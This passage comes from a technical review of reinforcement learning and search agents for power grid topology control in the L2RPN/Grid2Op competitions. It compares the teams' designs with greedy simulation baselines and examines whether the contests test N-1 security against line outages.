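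An afterstate is the grid just after the agent has switched something but before demand and generation change. Different actions can lead to the same layout, and what happens next depends mostly on the layout, so KAIST's networks work with layouts rather than individual actions. The actor outputs a target layout element by element, so a substation with 17 elements needs about 17 outputs instead of 65,536. The agent can change only one substation per step, and a hand-written rule determines which to change first.

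"Semi-Markov" refers to the timing. Since the agent sleeps while all loadings are below 90%, its decisions may be five minutes or two days apart. If the next decision comes $\tau$ steps after the present one, the value of action $a$ in state $s$ is

$$Q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=0}^{\tau-1} \gamma^k r_{t+k} + \gamma^{\tau} V(s_{t+\tau})\right]$$

where $V$ is the value of the state in which the agent next has to decide. An action that buys two quiet days thus gets credit for all the reward collected during them.

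The reward is total consumption divided by total generation, minus 0.9. The gap between consumption and generation is energy lost as heat in the lines, so the reward is higher when the lines are less heavily loaded. Training prioritized the scenarios that the do-nothing agent and the learning agent handled worst.

Both networks were graph neural networks, which pass information between connected parts of the grid. The team member describes them as a natural fit for power grids. But KAIST did poorly with this approach in the late 2020 contest, though Marot and colleagues add that the team was not very active in it.

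It is unclear whether this agent simulated its actions. Van der Sar and colleagues do not mark it as using simulation in their table, but they write elsewhere in the survey that only one agent, from 2019, did not use simulation.

### Baidu: evolution with the simulator in the loop

Baidu's team cut the list with simple expert systems and then trained an ordinary neural network with four layers to rank what was left. Zhou, Zeng and colleagues (2021), in *Action Set Based Policy Optimization for Safe Power Grid Management*, describe the result. The network gives each action a probability, and the 100 most probable form a shortlist $A$. The agent simulates each of them, throws out any that violate a constraint, and picks

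$$a_t = \arg\min_{a \in A}\; \max_i \frac{I_i(a)}{I_i^{\max}}$$

where $I_i(a)$ is the predicted current on line $i$ after action $a$ and $I_i^{\max}$ is that line's limit. In words, it takes the action that leaves the worst-loaded line best off.

This arrangement rules out the usual way of training a network, in which a program calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the result, then adjusts the weights to improve it. Here the simulator comes between the network's output and the action, and the program can't trace a weight's effect through it.

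Baidu used evolution strategies instead, which need only the final score. The program makes many copies of the network, adds random noise to the weights of each copy, and lets every copy run the grid with its simulator check in place. It then shifts the original weights $\theta$ towards the copies that did well:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \frac{\alpha}{n\sigma} \sum_{i=1}^{n} R_i\, \epsilon_i$$

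where $\epsilon_i$ is the noise in copy $i$, $R_i$ is the total reward that copy earned, $n$ is the number of copies, $\sigma$ sets the size of the noise and $\alpha$ the size of the step. According to Marot and colleagues, the reward was simply how long the agent survived.

Baidu was stuck at about 45 points, like its closest rivals, until ten days before the contest ended. Marot and colleagues attribute a gain of ten points to the evolutionary training, which Baidu introduced late in the contest.

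Training takes a lot of computing. Zhou and colleagues report that each update uses 10,000 episodes and takes about an hour on 500 processors, and that performance is good after roughly a hundred updates. At that rate, training takes about four days. Marot and colleagues give the training time as 30 minutes on 500 cores, which cannot be the full training time if Zhou and colleagues' figures are right.

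Zhou and colleagues varied the length of the shortlist to find out whether the agent did well because of its network or because it tested 100 actions. With a shortlist of one, which amounts to having no check, their method did about as well as earlier reinforcement learning. Performance rose as the list grew. They then let agents trained with different list lengths each test 100 actions, and those trained with longer lists still did better. Training with the check had evidently taught the network to fill the shortlist with better candidates.

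### Huawei: copy a search, then improve on it

Huawei built its runner-up agent for the robustness track in four stages, named Teacher, Tutor, Junior and Senior. The Teacher is the brute-force search that produced the list of 208 actions. The Tutor is a working agent that simulates all 208 whenever there is trouble and takes the best. The Junior is a neural network trained to predict which action the Tutor would take, a technique called imitation learning. The Senior starts as a copy of the Junior and improves by trial and error.

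For this last stage, the team used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the most common algorithm in van der Sar and colleagues' survey. PPO compares the reward that followed an action with the reward the critic had predicted. The difference is the advantage, $\hat{A}_t$. If it is positive, the algorithm makes the action more likely, but it limits how far the policy can move in one update. It maximises

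$$\mathbb{E}\left[\min\left(w_t \hat{A}_t,\; \mathrm{clip}(w_t, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\, \hat{A}_t\right)\right]$$

where $w_t$ is the probability of the action under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. The clip function holds this ratio near 1, so that a few lucky episodes can't wreck a policy that already works. This matters when the policy starts out with everything the Tutor had to teach.

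The reward is designed to drop sharply when the highest loading $\rho_{\max}$ reaches 95%. Each step earns $2 - \rho_{\max}$ below that level and $2 - 2\rho_{\max}$ from there on, so the reward falls from 1.06 at 94% to 0.08 at 96%. A blackout subtracts 300 points and finishing the scenario adds 500. The team also activated the Senior at 90% loading during training but only at 99.9% in the contest. Van der Sar and colleagues suggest that teams use a lower threshold in training because an agent that rarely acts collects experience slowly.

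Marot and colleagues report approximate scores of 40 to 45 points for the Tutor, 40 for the Junior, and close to 50 for the Senior. They describe the last step as a ten-point gain over imitation. The Senior's gain over the Tutor, which contains no learning, is between five and ten points.

### enliteAI: tree search as the trainer

The 2022 winner, Maze-RL, came from the Austrian company enliteAI. Its agent adapts AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that mastered chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. In *Power Grid Congestion Management via Topology Optimization with AlphaZero* (2022), Dorfer, Fuxjäger and colleagues argue that grid control suits this approach because it also involves long sequences of choices, and because fast, accurate simulators already exist.

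The search builds a tree of possible futures. Its root is the present state, each branch is an action, and each new node is the next state in which the grid needs attention. To decide which branch to explore next, the program uses a formula that Zetto, Schäfer and Huang (2026), in *Learning to Run Power Networks*, write as

$$a = \arg\max_a \left( Q(s,a) + c\, P(s,a)\, \frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1 + N(s,a)} \right)$$

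Here $Q$ is the average result found so far along a branch, $P$ is the probability the policy network gives the action, $N$ counts visits to each branch, and the constant $c$ sets how much the search explores. The second term is large for actions with a high $P$ and few visits. It shrinks with each visit, so the choice comes to depend mostly on $Q$. Training then adjusts the network to predict the action the search chose, so the next search starts with better suggestions.

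DeepMind used thousands of specialised chips for this. Dorfer and colleagues had 64 processor cores and one graphics card, so they cut corners with knowledge of the domain. Their search stops as soon as it has found enough actions that lead to a quiet period. It chooses the action whose branch keeps the grid running longest, where AlphaZero chooses the most visited one. In AlphaZero, the network that suggests moves also learns to estimate how good a position is. Dorfer and colleagues found that this worked worse than simply assuming that the present reward will continue:

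$$v_t = \sum_{j=0}^{h} \gamma^{j} r_t$$

for some long horizon $h$. Loadings seldom change much within a few steps, and nobody can predict the faults that do change them. While no line is overloaded, the reward is $e^{-u - 0.5k}$, where $k$ is the number of lines out of service and $u$ is the amount by which the highest loading exceeds 50%. With the worst line at 90%, it is 0.67 if every line is in service and 0.41 if one is out.

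In Dorfer and colleagues' tests, the full tree search had access to the actual future of each scenario, which no operator has, so they treat its result as an upper limit. The version meant for practical use works from a shortlist instead. It first looks for a single topology action or a single redispatch that clears the congestion in simulation, and chooses the topology action if both work. If neither does, it takes the neural network's top five topology actions and searches for the best redispatch to go with each. It does this by drawing random redispatch plans, simulating them, and concentrating the next draw around the best. Keeping five actions was worthwhile because the network's first choice was the best one to combine with redispatch only 65% of the time.

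On 520 test runs, this combined agent survived 82% of all steps, compared with 75% for an agent that used only redispatch and curtailment. It also used 60% less redispatch and curtailment per step, which is probably more interesting to transmission system operators because they pay for redispatch.

Zetto and colleagues rebuilt the design on the 14-substation grid and removed the network's guidance from the search. At its best, the unguided version survived almost as long as the guided one, and it needed less training. They suggest that the "intelligence" in grid control may lie more in the search and the physical rules of thumb than in the learned policy. However, their grid had only 203 actions, and an unguided search would be much harder with 2,000, let alone 70,000.

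### Why the agents simulate before they act

In the late 2020 contest, the top ten agents on each track all simulated actions before choosing one. Eight of the ten on one track and nine on the other used reinforcement learning. Marot and colleagues comment that these agents "did not totally trust RL only decisions" and call the simulation check a must-have.

There are good reasons to distrust a policy network's choice of action. The network outputs probabilities, and nothing in it guarantees that the most probable action is legal or safe. Teams can penalise bad actions during training, but, as Zhou and colleagues point out, a penalty only makes them rarer. On a grid where one wrong switch can set off a cascade, even rare bad actions may be too frequent. The simulator, by contrast, calculates the flows from physics in milliseconds.

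Dorfer and colleagues measured how much checking the network's choices in simulation helped their agent. When the agent carried out the network's first choice unchecked, it survived 50% of steps. When it simulated the network's top 25 choices and took the best, it survived 65%. Simulating all 2,000 actions on the list gave only 61%, presumably because the best action for the next five minutes is not always the best for the next few hours. Simulating the shortlist was also faster, averaging 34 milliseconds per step against 153 for the full list. The 2020 time limit allowed about 37 milliseconds per step, so only the shortlist would have met it.

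The second- and third-placed agents in 2022 used the same pipeline but without a learned policy to propose actions. The runner-up simulated a fixed list of 314 topology actions, and the third-placed agent drew 1,000 random combinations of line switching and redispatch each time the grid was in danger.

This division of labour mostly benefits a transmission system operator (TSO). The neural network, which nobody can fully explain, only suggests actions, and the final choice rests on a power flow calculation of the kind control rooms already use. A poor suggestion wastes a few milliseconds if the simulator catches it. The network can still do harm by leaving the right action off the shortlist, but a control room operator who is still looking for a remedy is then no worse off than without the tool.

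The simulator becomes the weak point. In the competitions, its errors come mainly from the forecasts. A real control room's model can also have the wrong position for a switch or the wrong limit for a line, and an agent that relies on the model will act on the error. Zhou and colleagues say that their method "strictly" meets the grid's constraints, but they also note that the simulated state may deviate from the actual one, so an action that meets the constraints in simulation could still violate them on the grid.

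Even a perfect model answers only the question the agent puts to it, and most of these agents ask for the lowest maximum loading with the lines now in service. On the three-line grid, that leads to a bad choice:

| Busbar layout at substation A | Highest loading now | Highest loading after the worst single line failure |
|---|---|---|
| No split | 107% | 142% |
| Line 1 alone with the 70 MW generator | 93% | 93% |
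| Line 2 alone with the 70 MW generator | 80% | 120% |
| Line 1 alone with no generator | 80% | 160% |

An agent that follows Baidu's formula would reject the split at 93% and take one of the splits at 80%, after which a single failure can overload a line. In either version, giving the 70 MW generator its own line also means that the generator is cut off if that line fails. More training would not help, because the formula determines the final choice.

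The solution is to simulate failures as well, which multiplies the computing time. Dorfer and colleagues include this step in their sketch of a control-room assistant. It searches for remedies, checks whether the resulting layouts would withstand line failures, and shows the operator a ranked list. The operator then tests one and confirms it. They also propose using the agent to plan a day ahead, when there is far more time for such checks.

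### How the top three agents of 2020 behaved

Agents can keep the same grid running in ways that would feel very different to control room operators. Marot and colleagues compared the three leading agents on the robustness track across the test weeks. The agents came from Baidu, Huawei and the grid company State Grid of China.

| | Baidu | Huawei | State Grid of China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substation changes | 299 | 173 | 296 |
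| Different substations used | 18 | 20 | 16 |
| Longest run of consecutive changes | 6 | 5 | 15 |

All three agents usually changed one substation and then went back to doing nothing. This pattern accounts for more than 70% of each agent's interventions and more than 80% of Huawei's. Baidu's agent made short runs of two or three changes more often than the other two did. State Grid's sometimes made much longer runs, with up to 15 changes in a row and as many as seven substations involved.

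These totals aren't adjusted for survival time. An agent that survives longer has more time to act, which may explain part of Baidu's high count. Huawei's agent made 42% fewer changes than State Grid's, which is a more informative comparison because their scores were only about two points apart.

Long switching sequences matter to operators because switching wears out equipment, which is partly why the competition limits how often an agent may use the same substation. Each change also leaves the grid in an intermediate state that must itself be safe, in case the next change fails or comes late. At one substation per five-minute step, a sequence of 15 changes takes 75 minutes, and an operator would have to approve a new change at every step.

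Such a run would also be hard to approve in advance. Baidu's agent simulates only one step ahead, so it made the six changes as separate decisions, each after seeing the result of the last, and had no six-step plan that anyone could review. A tree search can produce a plan, but the plan stays valid only while the forecasts are accurate.

Marot and colleagues suggest that operators might prefer Baidu's mid-sized sequences, but they give no evidence from operators. Huawei's agent, which makes one change and then waits, seems at least as easy to supervise.

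## Controlled comparisons of learned agents and simple rules

The results of the adaptability track of late 2020 are a good reason to doubt that learning explains the agents' success. Huawei's rule-based runner-up, which simulated actions from an ordered list of 200, finished only 1.74 points behind Baidu's learned agent. Marot and colleagues comment that this limits how much of the results can be credited to machine learning. A similar program came fifth on the robustness track with 41.38 points, but it was almost 18 points behind Baidu.

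A leaderboard cannot explain either gap, because the entries differed in their action lists, thresholds, use of redispatch and learning methods. Controlled studies try to hold most of these other factors fixed. They usually compare the learned agent with a greedy agent, which follows the standard pipeline but simulates every action on its list instead of a learned shortlist. Greedy agents have been hard to beat, even though they need no training and plan only five minutes ahead.

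### The 2020 runner-up with and without reinforcement learning

Huawei's robustness agent suits a controlled comparison because it came in two versions, the greedy Tutor and the Senior, which uses reinforcement learning. In *Managing power grids through topology actions*, Lehna, Viebahn and colleagues (2023) improved the Tutor by adding 300 actions that hold up well when a line fails, and a rule that returns substations to their original layout when every line's loading is below 80%. They then trained a new Senior with the same full set of 508 actions and the same rule.

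Each agent ran through the contest's 24 test weeks thirty times, using a different random seed each time to set chance events such as the opponent's attacks.

| Agent | Mean score | Standard deviation across seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Older expert system | 26.45 | 4.52 |
| Original Tutor | 38.44 | 4.19 |
| Tutor with the extra actions | 41.88 | 4.11 |
| Tutor with the extra actions and the return rule | 48.90 | 4.67 |
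| New Senior with both | 49.12 | 4.08 |

The two changes to the Tutor added more than ten points. Reinforcement learning then added 0.22 points, which could easily be chance (p = 0.85). The 95% confidence interval for its contribution, based on the spread across seeds, runs from about −2 to +2.5 points, so this Senior cannot have been much better than the improved Tutor. Lehna and colleagues conclude that success depends mainly on having the right set of actions.

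Their Senior agent also uses the simulator, working down the policy's ranking until it finds a suitable action, so the experiment measures only what a learned ranking adds to simulation. Both agents could use only single topology actions and line reconnections. Baidu's winning agent, which could also redispatch power plants, scored 59.26 points, well above anything in the table. Learning may have contributed more to that result, but this experiment can't separate the effect of learning from that of redispatch.

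The study also does not confirm an earlier claim by Marot and colleagues that reinforcement learning gave Huawei's original Senior a ten-point gain over imitation. Lehna and colleagues left that agent out because it performed poorly on all thirty seeds under a newer version of Grid2Op. Whatever the cause, the original Tutor still worked under that version.

The standard deviations are another reason to give little weight to small leaderboard gaps, such as the 1.74 points on the adaptability track. The same agent's score on the same 24 weeks typically changes by more than four points between seeds, although scores probably varied less on the adaptability track because it had no opponent.

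### Changing one component at a time

Van der Sar and colleagues started with a plain PPO agent on the 14-substation grid and changed one design choice at a time. The agent acts on its policy's choice without simulating a shortlist of actions. They trained each version five times and tested it on month-long scenarios held out from training. The greedy agent completed every scenario, the plain PPO agent completed 78.6%, and the do-nothing agent completed none.

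| Component | Versions | Scenarios completed |
|---|---|---|
| Loading that triggers the policy | 80%, 90%, 95%, 99% | 13.0%, 46.6%, 78.6%, 92.6% |
| Action list | 178, 133, 73, 9 actions | 74.6%, 78.6%, 53.6%, 27.0% |
| Observations | Full set, line loadings only | 78.0%, 92.8% |
| Return to original layout | Never, best setting | 78.6%, 88.8% |
| Reward | Six different functions | 71.6% to 81.0% |
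| Curriculum (easy conditions first) | Without, with | 78.6%, 81.6% |
| Automatic line reconnection | Without, with | 79.7%, 78.6% |

The trigger, which was set by hand, mattered more than any other choice. Raising it from 80% to 99% increased the completion rate by almost 80 percentage points, while the choice of reward function changed the rate by less than ten. The policy performed best when it had few occasions to act and received little information, which suggests that much of its poor performance came from acting when it should have left the grid alone.

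But these results depend on the training settings. When van der Sar and colleagues repeated some of the experiments with different hyperparameters (settings of the learning algorithm, such as how many examples it uses per update), the agent performed best with a larger set of observations, and it did better with the 73-action list than before. The table is therefore better evidence of how this PPO agent learns than of what information a grid controller needs.

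They then combined the best choices into an agent called Rainbow, which completed 94.0% of scenarios. Restoring the original observations raised this to 97.8%, and dropping the curriculum raised it to 97.2%, so the gains from separate improvements don't simply add up. They chose Rainbow's settings on the same scenarios they used to score it, which probably inflated its score. Even so, neither Rainbow nor any of its variants matched the greedy agent's 100%.

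When an opponent attacked lines, no agent completed a scenario. The greedy agent survived 9.0% of the steps, or about two and a half days out of 28, and Rainbow survived 8.6%. A greedy agent limited to nine well-chosen actions did slightly better, at 9.9%. Van der Sar and colleagues suspect that the opponent was too harsh, so these figures are weak evidence of how either kind of agent would cope with ordinary faults.

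The opponent did change which rules were useful. Without attacks, reconnecting lines automatically made no difference because lines were rarely out of service. With attacks, it raised the plain PPO agent's survival from 2.4% to 4.7% of steps. Almost every successful team uses this rule, but an experiment without line failures would have shown no benefit from it.

### Tree search and the case against "pure" learning

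The August 2026 study by Zetto and colleagues also used the 14-substation grid. Their version of Rainbow survived 91.80% of steps. Their AlphaZero-style agent survived 92.83% with the 2022 winner's reward and 98.43% with a binary reward, which gives one point for each step the grid survives and zero otherwise. They conclude that pure reinforcement learning is not enough, and that a reliable controller also needs hand-written rules, a binary reward and observations limited to line loadings.

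Zetto and colleagues have strong evidence for the binary reward, at least for tree search. With it, their agent survived 7,937 of 8,064 steps, compared with 4,484 for a reward that combined four weighted goals. They suggest that a survival reward suits their search because the search also selects the branch that survives longest. The benefit may not extend to other algorithms. When Van der Sar and colleagues gave their PPO agent a constant reward for survival, the agent completed 78.4% of scenarios instead of 78.6%.

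The case for narrow observations is weaker. Agents given only line loadings reached 7,340 steps, and agents given all observations reached 7,287, a difference of less than 1%. The smaller set did make training faster and steadier.

The AlphaZero-style agent used the hand-written rules throughout, so its results can't show how much they contributed. The plain topology PPO agent in the study survived only 40.3% of steps, but it also differed from Rainbow in ways other than its rules. Van der Sar and colleagues' one-at-a-time experiments are better evidence that rules matter.

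Zetto and colleagues also describe their best agent as "effectively solving" the benchmark, but they do not compare it with a greedy agent. In van der Sar and colleagues' tests, an untrained greedy agent completed every scenario on a grid of this size. The AlphaZero-style agent needed about 40 million training steps, compared with 100,000 for Rainbow. Its score is the average of the peak scores from four training runs, which tends to be higher than the score of an agent chosen in advance.

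### Imitating the simulator on a larger grid

On the 14-substation grid, the greedy agent already completes every scenario when there are no attacks, so a learned agent has little room to show an advantage. In *Learning Topology Actions for Power Grid Control*, Hassouna, Holzhüter and colleagues (2025) compared agents on the 118-substation grid from the 2022 contest, and a learned agent performed best.

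Their agent uses imitation learning without reinforcement learning. Ordinary imitation, as in Huawei's Junior, trains the network only on the action that a greedy teacher chose, which is called a hard label. The teacher has simulated every other action as well, and hard labels throw those results away. Hassouna and colleagues keep them by giving each action $a$ in state $s$ a soft label:

$$\Psi(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{(1-\rho_a)/\tau}}{\sum_b e^{(1-\rho_b)/\tau}}$$

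where $\rho_a$ is the highest line loading after action $a$, the sum runs over all actions $b$, and $\tau$ is 0.01. Suppose three actions would bring the highest loading down to 85%, 86% and 95%. The hard labels are 1, 0 and 0. The soft labels are about 0.73, 0.27 and almost zero, so the network learns that the first two actions are nearly as good as each other.

They tested the agents on RTE's 52 test weeks with twenty seeds, using topology actions and automatic line reconnection only.

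| Agent | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Greedy teacher | 37.91 |
| Graph neural network with hard labels | 38.28 |
| Retrained version of Huawei's Senior | 39.40 |
| The same lineage with a search for robust layouts | 41.81 |
| Graph neural network with soft labels | 43.84 |

The network scored almost six points higher than its teacher with the same list of actions. The hard-label network used the same procedure and gained almost nothing, so the soft labels must account for most of the improvement. This is probably the clearest controlled evidence that learning can add something to simulation. enliteAI likewise found, on the same grid, that simulating a network's top 25 choices worked better than simulating all 2,000.

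The two agents in the middle of the table that descend from Huawei's design both use reinforcement learning. The soft-label network leads the better of them by two points, a difference that falls just short of the usual 5% significance level in an unpaired test on the published means and standard deviations. A version that also checks for line failures scored 44.43.

We don't know whether the new agent beats the older winners. Hassouna and colleagues took 2,000 of their 2,030 actions from Maze-RL, the 2022 winner, but did not test Maze-RL. The winner at Delft scored 58.98 on the same grid, but that contest allowed redispatch and curtailment, so the score can't be compared directly with the new agent's.

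### Building the physics into the policy

Dogoulis and Cordy (2026), in *Risk Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control*, kept reinforcement learning but gave the policy a prediction of what each action would do. They first train a graph neural network on simulator results until it can estimate the highest line loading after any action. When the grid is in danger, the agent keeps the 64 or 512 permitted actions with the lowest predicted loadings. It then adjusts the PPO policy's score $\ell(a)$ for each of these:

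$$\tilde{\ell}(a) = \ell(a) - \frac{\beta}{\tau}\,\hat{R}(a)$$

where $\hat{R}(a)$ is the predicted loading, $\tau$ determines how sharply the predictions separate good actions from bad ones, and $\beta$ sets how much they count. The adjusted scores become probabilities. The name comes from the Gibbs distribution in physics, in which states with higher energy are exponentially less likely. Here, predicted loading takes the place of energy.

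On the 14-substation grid, the new agent and the greedy agent both survived every step. On the 36-substation grid, the new agent survived 1,774 of 2,017 steps, compared with 1,391 for plain PPO, and earned 94.6% of the greedy agent's reward. On the largest grid tested, the 118-substation grid from the Paris region contest, it survived 435 steps, or about a day and a half, compared with 113 for plain PPO.

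Dogoulis and Cordy's agent did not beat the older approach on that grid. A topology-only version of the LJN agent, which they describe as an adaptation of the contest's winning solution, lasted 718 steps. They attribute part of the gap to limiting their own agent to one action per step, while the contest allowed one in each of three zones. They tested on only five weeks per grid, so one unusually hard or easy week could change the averages considerably, and they give no measure of spread.

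### Is a learned policy faster?

A learned agent that matches a simple rule's score could still be useful if it reached that score sooner, planned several moves ahead, or found remedies that experts had not listed. Speed is the easiest of these advantages to measure.

De Jong, Viebahn and Shapovalova (2024), in *Imitation Learning for Intra-Day Power Grid Operation through Topology Actions*, trained ordinary neural networks to copy rule-based agents on the 14-substation grid. They scored each agent by the share of single days it completed. They also built hybrids that add a small number of simulations to the network's choice.

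| Test | Greedy agent | Learned agent |
|---|---|---|
| Van der Sar and colleagues, 14 substations | 370 ms, 100% of scenarios | Rainbow: 2.7 ms, 94.0% |
| De Jong and colleagues, 14 substations | 677 ms, 99.73% of days | Network alone: 0.6 ms, 96.27%. Hybrid: 33 ms, 99.85% |
| Dogoulis and Cordy, 36 substations | 184 ms | 0.9 ms, 94.6% of the greedy agent's reward |

The times in the last row are averages per step, probably including steps on which the agent did nothing, so they aren't comparable with the others. Within each row, the learned policy is more than a hundred times faster.

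Without extra simulations, the network is faster than the greedy agent but less reliable. It failed on 3.73% of days, almost fourteen times the greedy agent's 0.27%, though De Jong and colleagues describe it as only slightly worse than the rule-based agents. The hybrid removes this difference and is still about twenty times faster than the greedy agent. Under random line outages, the network alone completed 86.3% of days, compared with 81.8% for the greedy agent and 93.8% for the hybrid.

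Speed matters more when less time is available. The 2020 contest's tight time limit favoured fast agents, but the simulated operator has five minutes between steps, and 370 milliseconds is about a thousandth of that. At the greedy agent's rate of 2.8 milliseconds per action, one processor could test 2,000 actions in under six seconds. Testing would take longer on a larger grid, because each power flow calculation is bigger, but five minutes leaves plenty of time.

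Checking for faults uses up that time quickly. Testing each of the 2,000 actions against the loss of each of the 186 lines on the 2022 grid would take about 17 minutes at the same rate. If a neural network first cut the list to 25 actions, the check would take 13 seconds. Adding processors would also shorten the check, but the time saved here is a much better argument for learning than the time saved on a single round of simulations.

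### Do learned agents plan better or find new actions?

There is less evidence that planning helps. Marot and colleagues believe that learning to plan sequences of actions helped distinguish the best 2020 agents, and Baidu's agent saved the grid with combined actions when the others failed. But the researchers did not test this by removing the ability from an otherwise identical agent.

An agent can produce long sequences of actions without learning. De Jong and colleagues' second rule-based agent, which also simulates line failures, followed 36.4% of its actions with another at the next step, compared with 7.5% for the greedy agent. Neither agent plans ahead, but the second often chooses an action that leaves a line above the threshold, so it has to act again.

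Training for long-term reward has not clearly helped either. Hassouna and colleagues' network learned from one-step simulations and still scored at least as well as agents trained with reinforcement learning. Zetto and colleagues' results suggest that looking ahead helps, but their search did almost as well without a learned policy to guide it. Learning should matter most on a large grid where fixing a problem takes several steps and the first steps look useless by themselves, but none of these studies isolates that situation.

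A learned policy usually chooses from a list of actions produced by a brute-force search in the simulator, so claims that the policy found new actions often credit it with the search's results. The 300 actions that improved Huawei's Tutor came from such a search.

Dogoulis and Cordy offer a fairer test because their agent chooses from nearly the full set of actions, about 67,000 on the 36-substation grid and 73,000 on the 118-substation grid. It scored lower than exhaustive simulation on the smaller grid, and on the larger one it survived for less time than the LJN agent, which used a specially prepared action list.

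Learned policies can still offer a different remedy from the same list. In one run that Lehna and colleagues examined in detail, their Tutor agent tended to divert power from the busiest substation to the south-east and north-west, while their Senior agent sent it north-east. The two agents' average scores were almost the same. An operator might well want to see both options, especially if maintenance has ruled one of them out.

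### Why the scores are hard to combine

These agents can't all be ranked together, because even tests on the same grid can differ a lot. Van der Sar and colleagues and Zetto and colleagues both use month-long scenarios on the 14-substation grid, but the do-nothing agent survived 20.9% of steps in the first study and 10.5% in the second. That agent has nothing to train or tune, so the scenarios or the simulator settings must differ. The published numbers are therefore not enough to compare Zetto and colleagues' 98.43% with the greedy agent's 100%.

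It is also unclear which scenarios the 98.43% comes from. Zetto and colleagues write that they tested on scenarios held out from training, but the caption of their results table describes them as training scenarios.

Small software faults can matter as much as the choice of algorithm. Hassouna and colleagues noticed that Grid2Op rejected a substation action if it assigned a busbar to a disconnected line. This could block every action at a large substation after an attack, when the agent needed to act. When they removed the disconnected line from the command and retested the retrained Senior, its score rose from 37.13 to 39.40. That gain was about ten times the difference Lehna and colleagues had found between reinforcement learning and a good set of rules.

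## Tests of whether agents keep the grid safe against the loss of a line

Most contests since late 2020 have disconnected lines while the agents were running the grid. Grid2Op's *Opponent Modeling* describes the opponent that attacks the lines as "closely related" to the N-1 criterion, and Artelys writes that unexpected outages force agents to find strategies that withstand worst-case scenarios. The N-1 criterion requires that, before anything fails, the grid be able to withstand the loss of any single element. An attack removes one line at one moment, and the agent passes if it keeps the grid running afterwards. An agent can therefore survive an attack on a grid that isn't N-1 secure, either because losing that particular line was harmless or because the agent repaired the damage in time.

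Attacks also test very few of the possible faults. The 36-substation grid has 59 lines, so checking the loss of each line at each of a week's 2,016 steps would take almost 119,000 tests. The opponent used in late 2020 attacked once a day and chose from only ten lines.

Whether an agent passes can depend on which lines are tested. De Jong and colleagues ran their greedy agent on the 14-substation grid with one line out of service all day. The agent completed more than 96% of days for certain high-voltage lines, but it failed almost every day for most of the low-voltage lines.

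### What the contests scored

No edition scored N-1 security directly. The 2019 score measured spare capacity on the lines in service, and the 2020 and 2022 scores measured operating cost. *Learning to run a power network with trust* reports that operating cost made up 70% of the 2021 score and alarms the other 30%. The 2023 scoring code from Grid2Op (2023) combines the 2020 cost score with scores for alerts and for the use of renewable energy. None of these formulas has a term for what would happen if another line failed, so an agent could leave the grid one fault away from collapse all week and lose no points unless that fault occurred.

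The alerts in the 2023 competition come closest to testing whether agents keep the grid safe against the loss of a line. In Grid2Op's code, the alert reward compares the lines an agent raised alerts about with the attacks and blackouts that followed. To score well, an agent has to recognise outages it could not handle, which is useful information for an operator. But the agent earns these points for accurate warnings, and it can earn them while the grid remains insecure.

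Simulating outages improves warnings. *Learning to run a power network with trust* describes an alarm rule that reacted to overloads when a line was already out. The organisers then added simulations of losing each line that could be attacked. Over 24 month-long scenarios, useful alarms rose from 14 to 21 for a do-nothing agent and from 10 to 13 for an expert agent that relied heavily on simulation. Failure was harder to predict for the expert agent because its own actions resolved some of the dangers.

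### How the opponent picks its targets

Omnes, Marot and Donnot (2020), in *Adversarial Training for a Continuous Robustness Control Problem in Power Systems*, explain the design of the late 2020 opponent. They wanted attacks to be dangerous but also spread fairly evenly over the lines, so that participants could not predict them. Once in each 24-hour period, at a random time, the opponent disconnects one line for four hours, and the agent cannot reconnect it during that time. The probability of choosing line $i$ is

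$$P(i) = \frac{\rho_i / \bar{\rho}_i}{\sum_j \rho_j / \bar{\rho}_j}$$

where $\rho_i$ is the line's present loading and $\bar{\rho}_i$ is its average loading over time. A line at 60% that averages 30% is therefore twice as likely a target as a line at its usual 80%. The opponent favours lines that are busier than usual, which are not necessarily the busiest on the grid. In the three-line example, if the averages equal the loadings before the split, it would attack the critical line 1 only 28% of the time, less often than a purely random choice would.

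The ten lines that could be attacked also went out of service for maintenance. Omnes and colleagues chose them to keep the contest from becoming too difficult, since agents had already trained on those outages. But an agent could then learn to handle those ten outages without becoming any safer against the loss of the other 49 lines.

The organisers made the 2021 opponent less predictable. Attacks still came about once a day on average, but at irregular intervals, and they lasted between two and eight hours. The opponent still chose from a list of ten lines and attacked one at a time. Grid2Op also includes an opponent with a separate attacker for each area of the grid, so outages could overlap, which would go beyond N-1.

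### Whether training against attacks makes agents safer

Omnes and colleagues also measured N-1 security directly. They ran several agents through the 24 test weeks of late 2020 with the opponent switched off. At every step, they simulated the loss of each of the ten attackable lines and recorded whether anything overloaded. Their score gives 95% of the weight to the worst fifth of the outages, so with ten lines, a single dangerous outage removes about 78% of an agent's score for that step.

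Baidu's agent did clearly better than the others. For each of the ten lines, an outage was less likely to cause an overload under its control than under a baseline that only reconnects lines. The agents from Huawei and State Grid of China did about as well as that baseline at best. Yet in the contest setting, with the opponent attacking, Huawei's agent scored 52.42 and the baseline scored 10.76. An agent can therefore earn a high contest score with hardly any preventive security. Omnes and colleagues think that these agents relied on correcting problems after an attack. Their measure excludes these corrections because it is taken before the agent can respond.

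They credit adversarial training (training against an opponent) for the behaviour of Baidu's agent. Their comparison can't establish this, because all three late 2020 agents trained for a contest with the same opponent and only one became clearly more secure. Baidu's agent also returned substations to their original layout, which Huawei's did not, and that alone could have made it less vulnerable. Even Baidu's agent could not keep the grid secure throughout several weeks of high demand.

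Pan, Lee and colleagues (2021) ran a more controlled test in *Improving Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Power System Control with Adversarial Training*. They used reinforcement learning to train an attacker whose reward was the negative of the agent's. The attacker could disconnect a line every 50 steps from a list of about a sixth of the lines, which excluded those whose loss caused an immediate blackout. They then retrained KAIST's agent, the spring 2020 winner, against different attackers. The table shows the average number of steps the agent survived out of 864, or three days.

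| Attacker used in training | No attacks | Random line | Random, weighted by power flow | Learned attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 738 | 65 | 44 | 46 |
| Random line | 746 | 102 | 141 | 24 |
| Random, weighted by power flow | 776 | 91 | 108 | 39 |
| Learned attacker | 864 | 308 | 419 | 333 |

Training against the learned attacker helped a lot, even when there were no attacks, but the agent still failed after 26 to 35 hours on average under attack. Training against weighted random attacks, the method most like the contest's, helped much less and gave no protection against the learned attacker. Pan and colleagues kept the attacker fixed while they retrained the agent. A real attacker could adapt to the new agent, so 333 steps may be optimistic.

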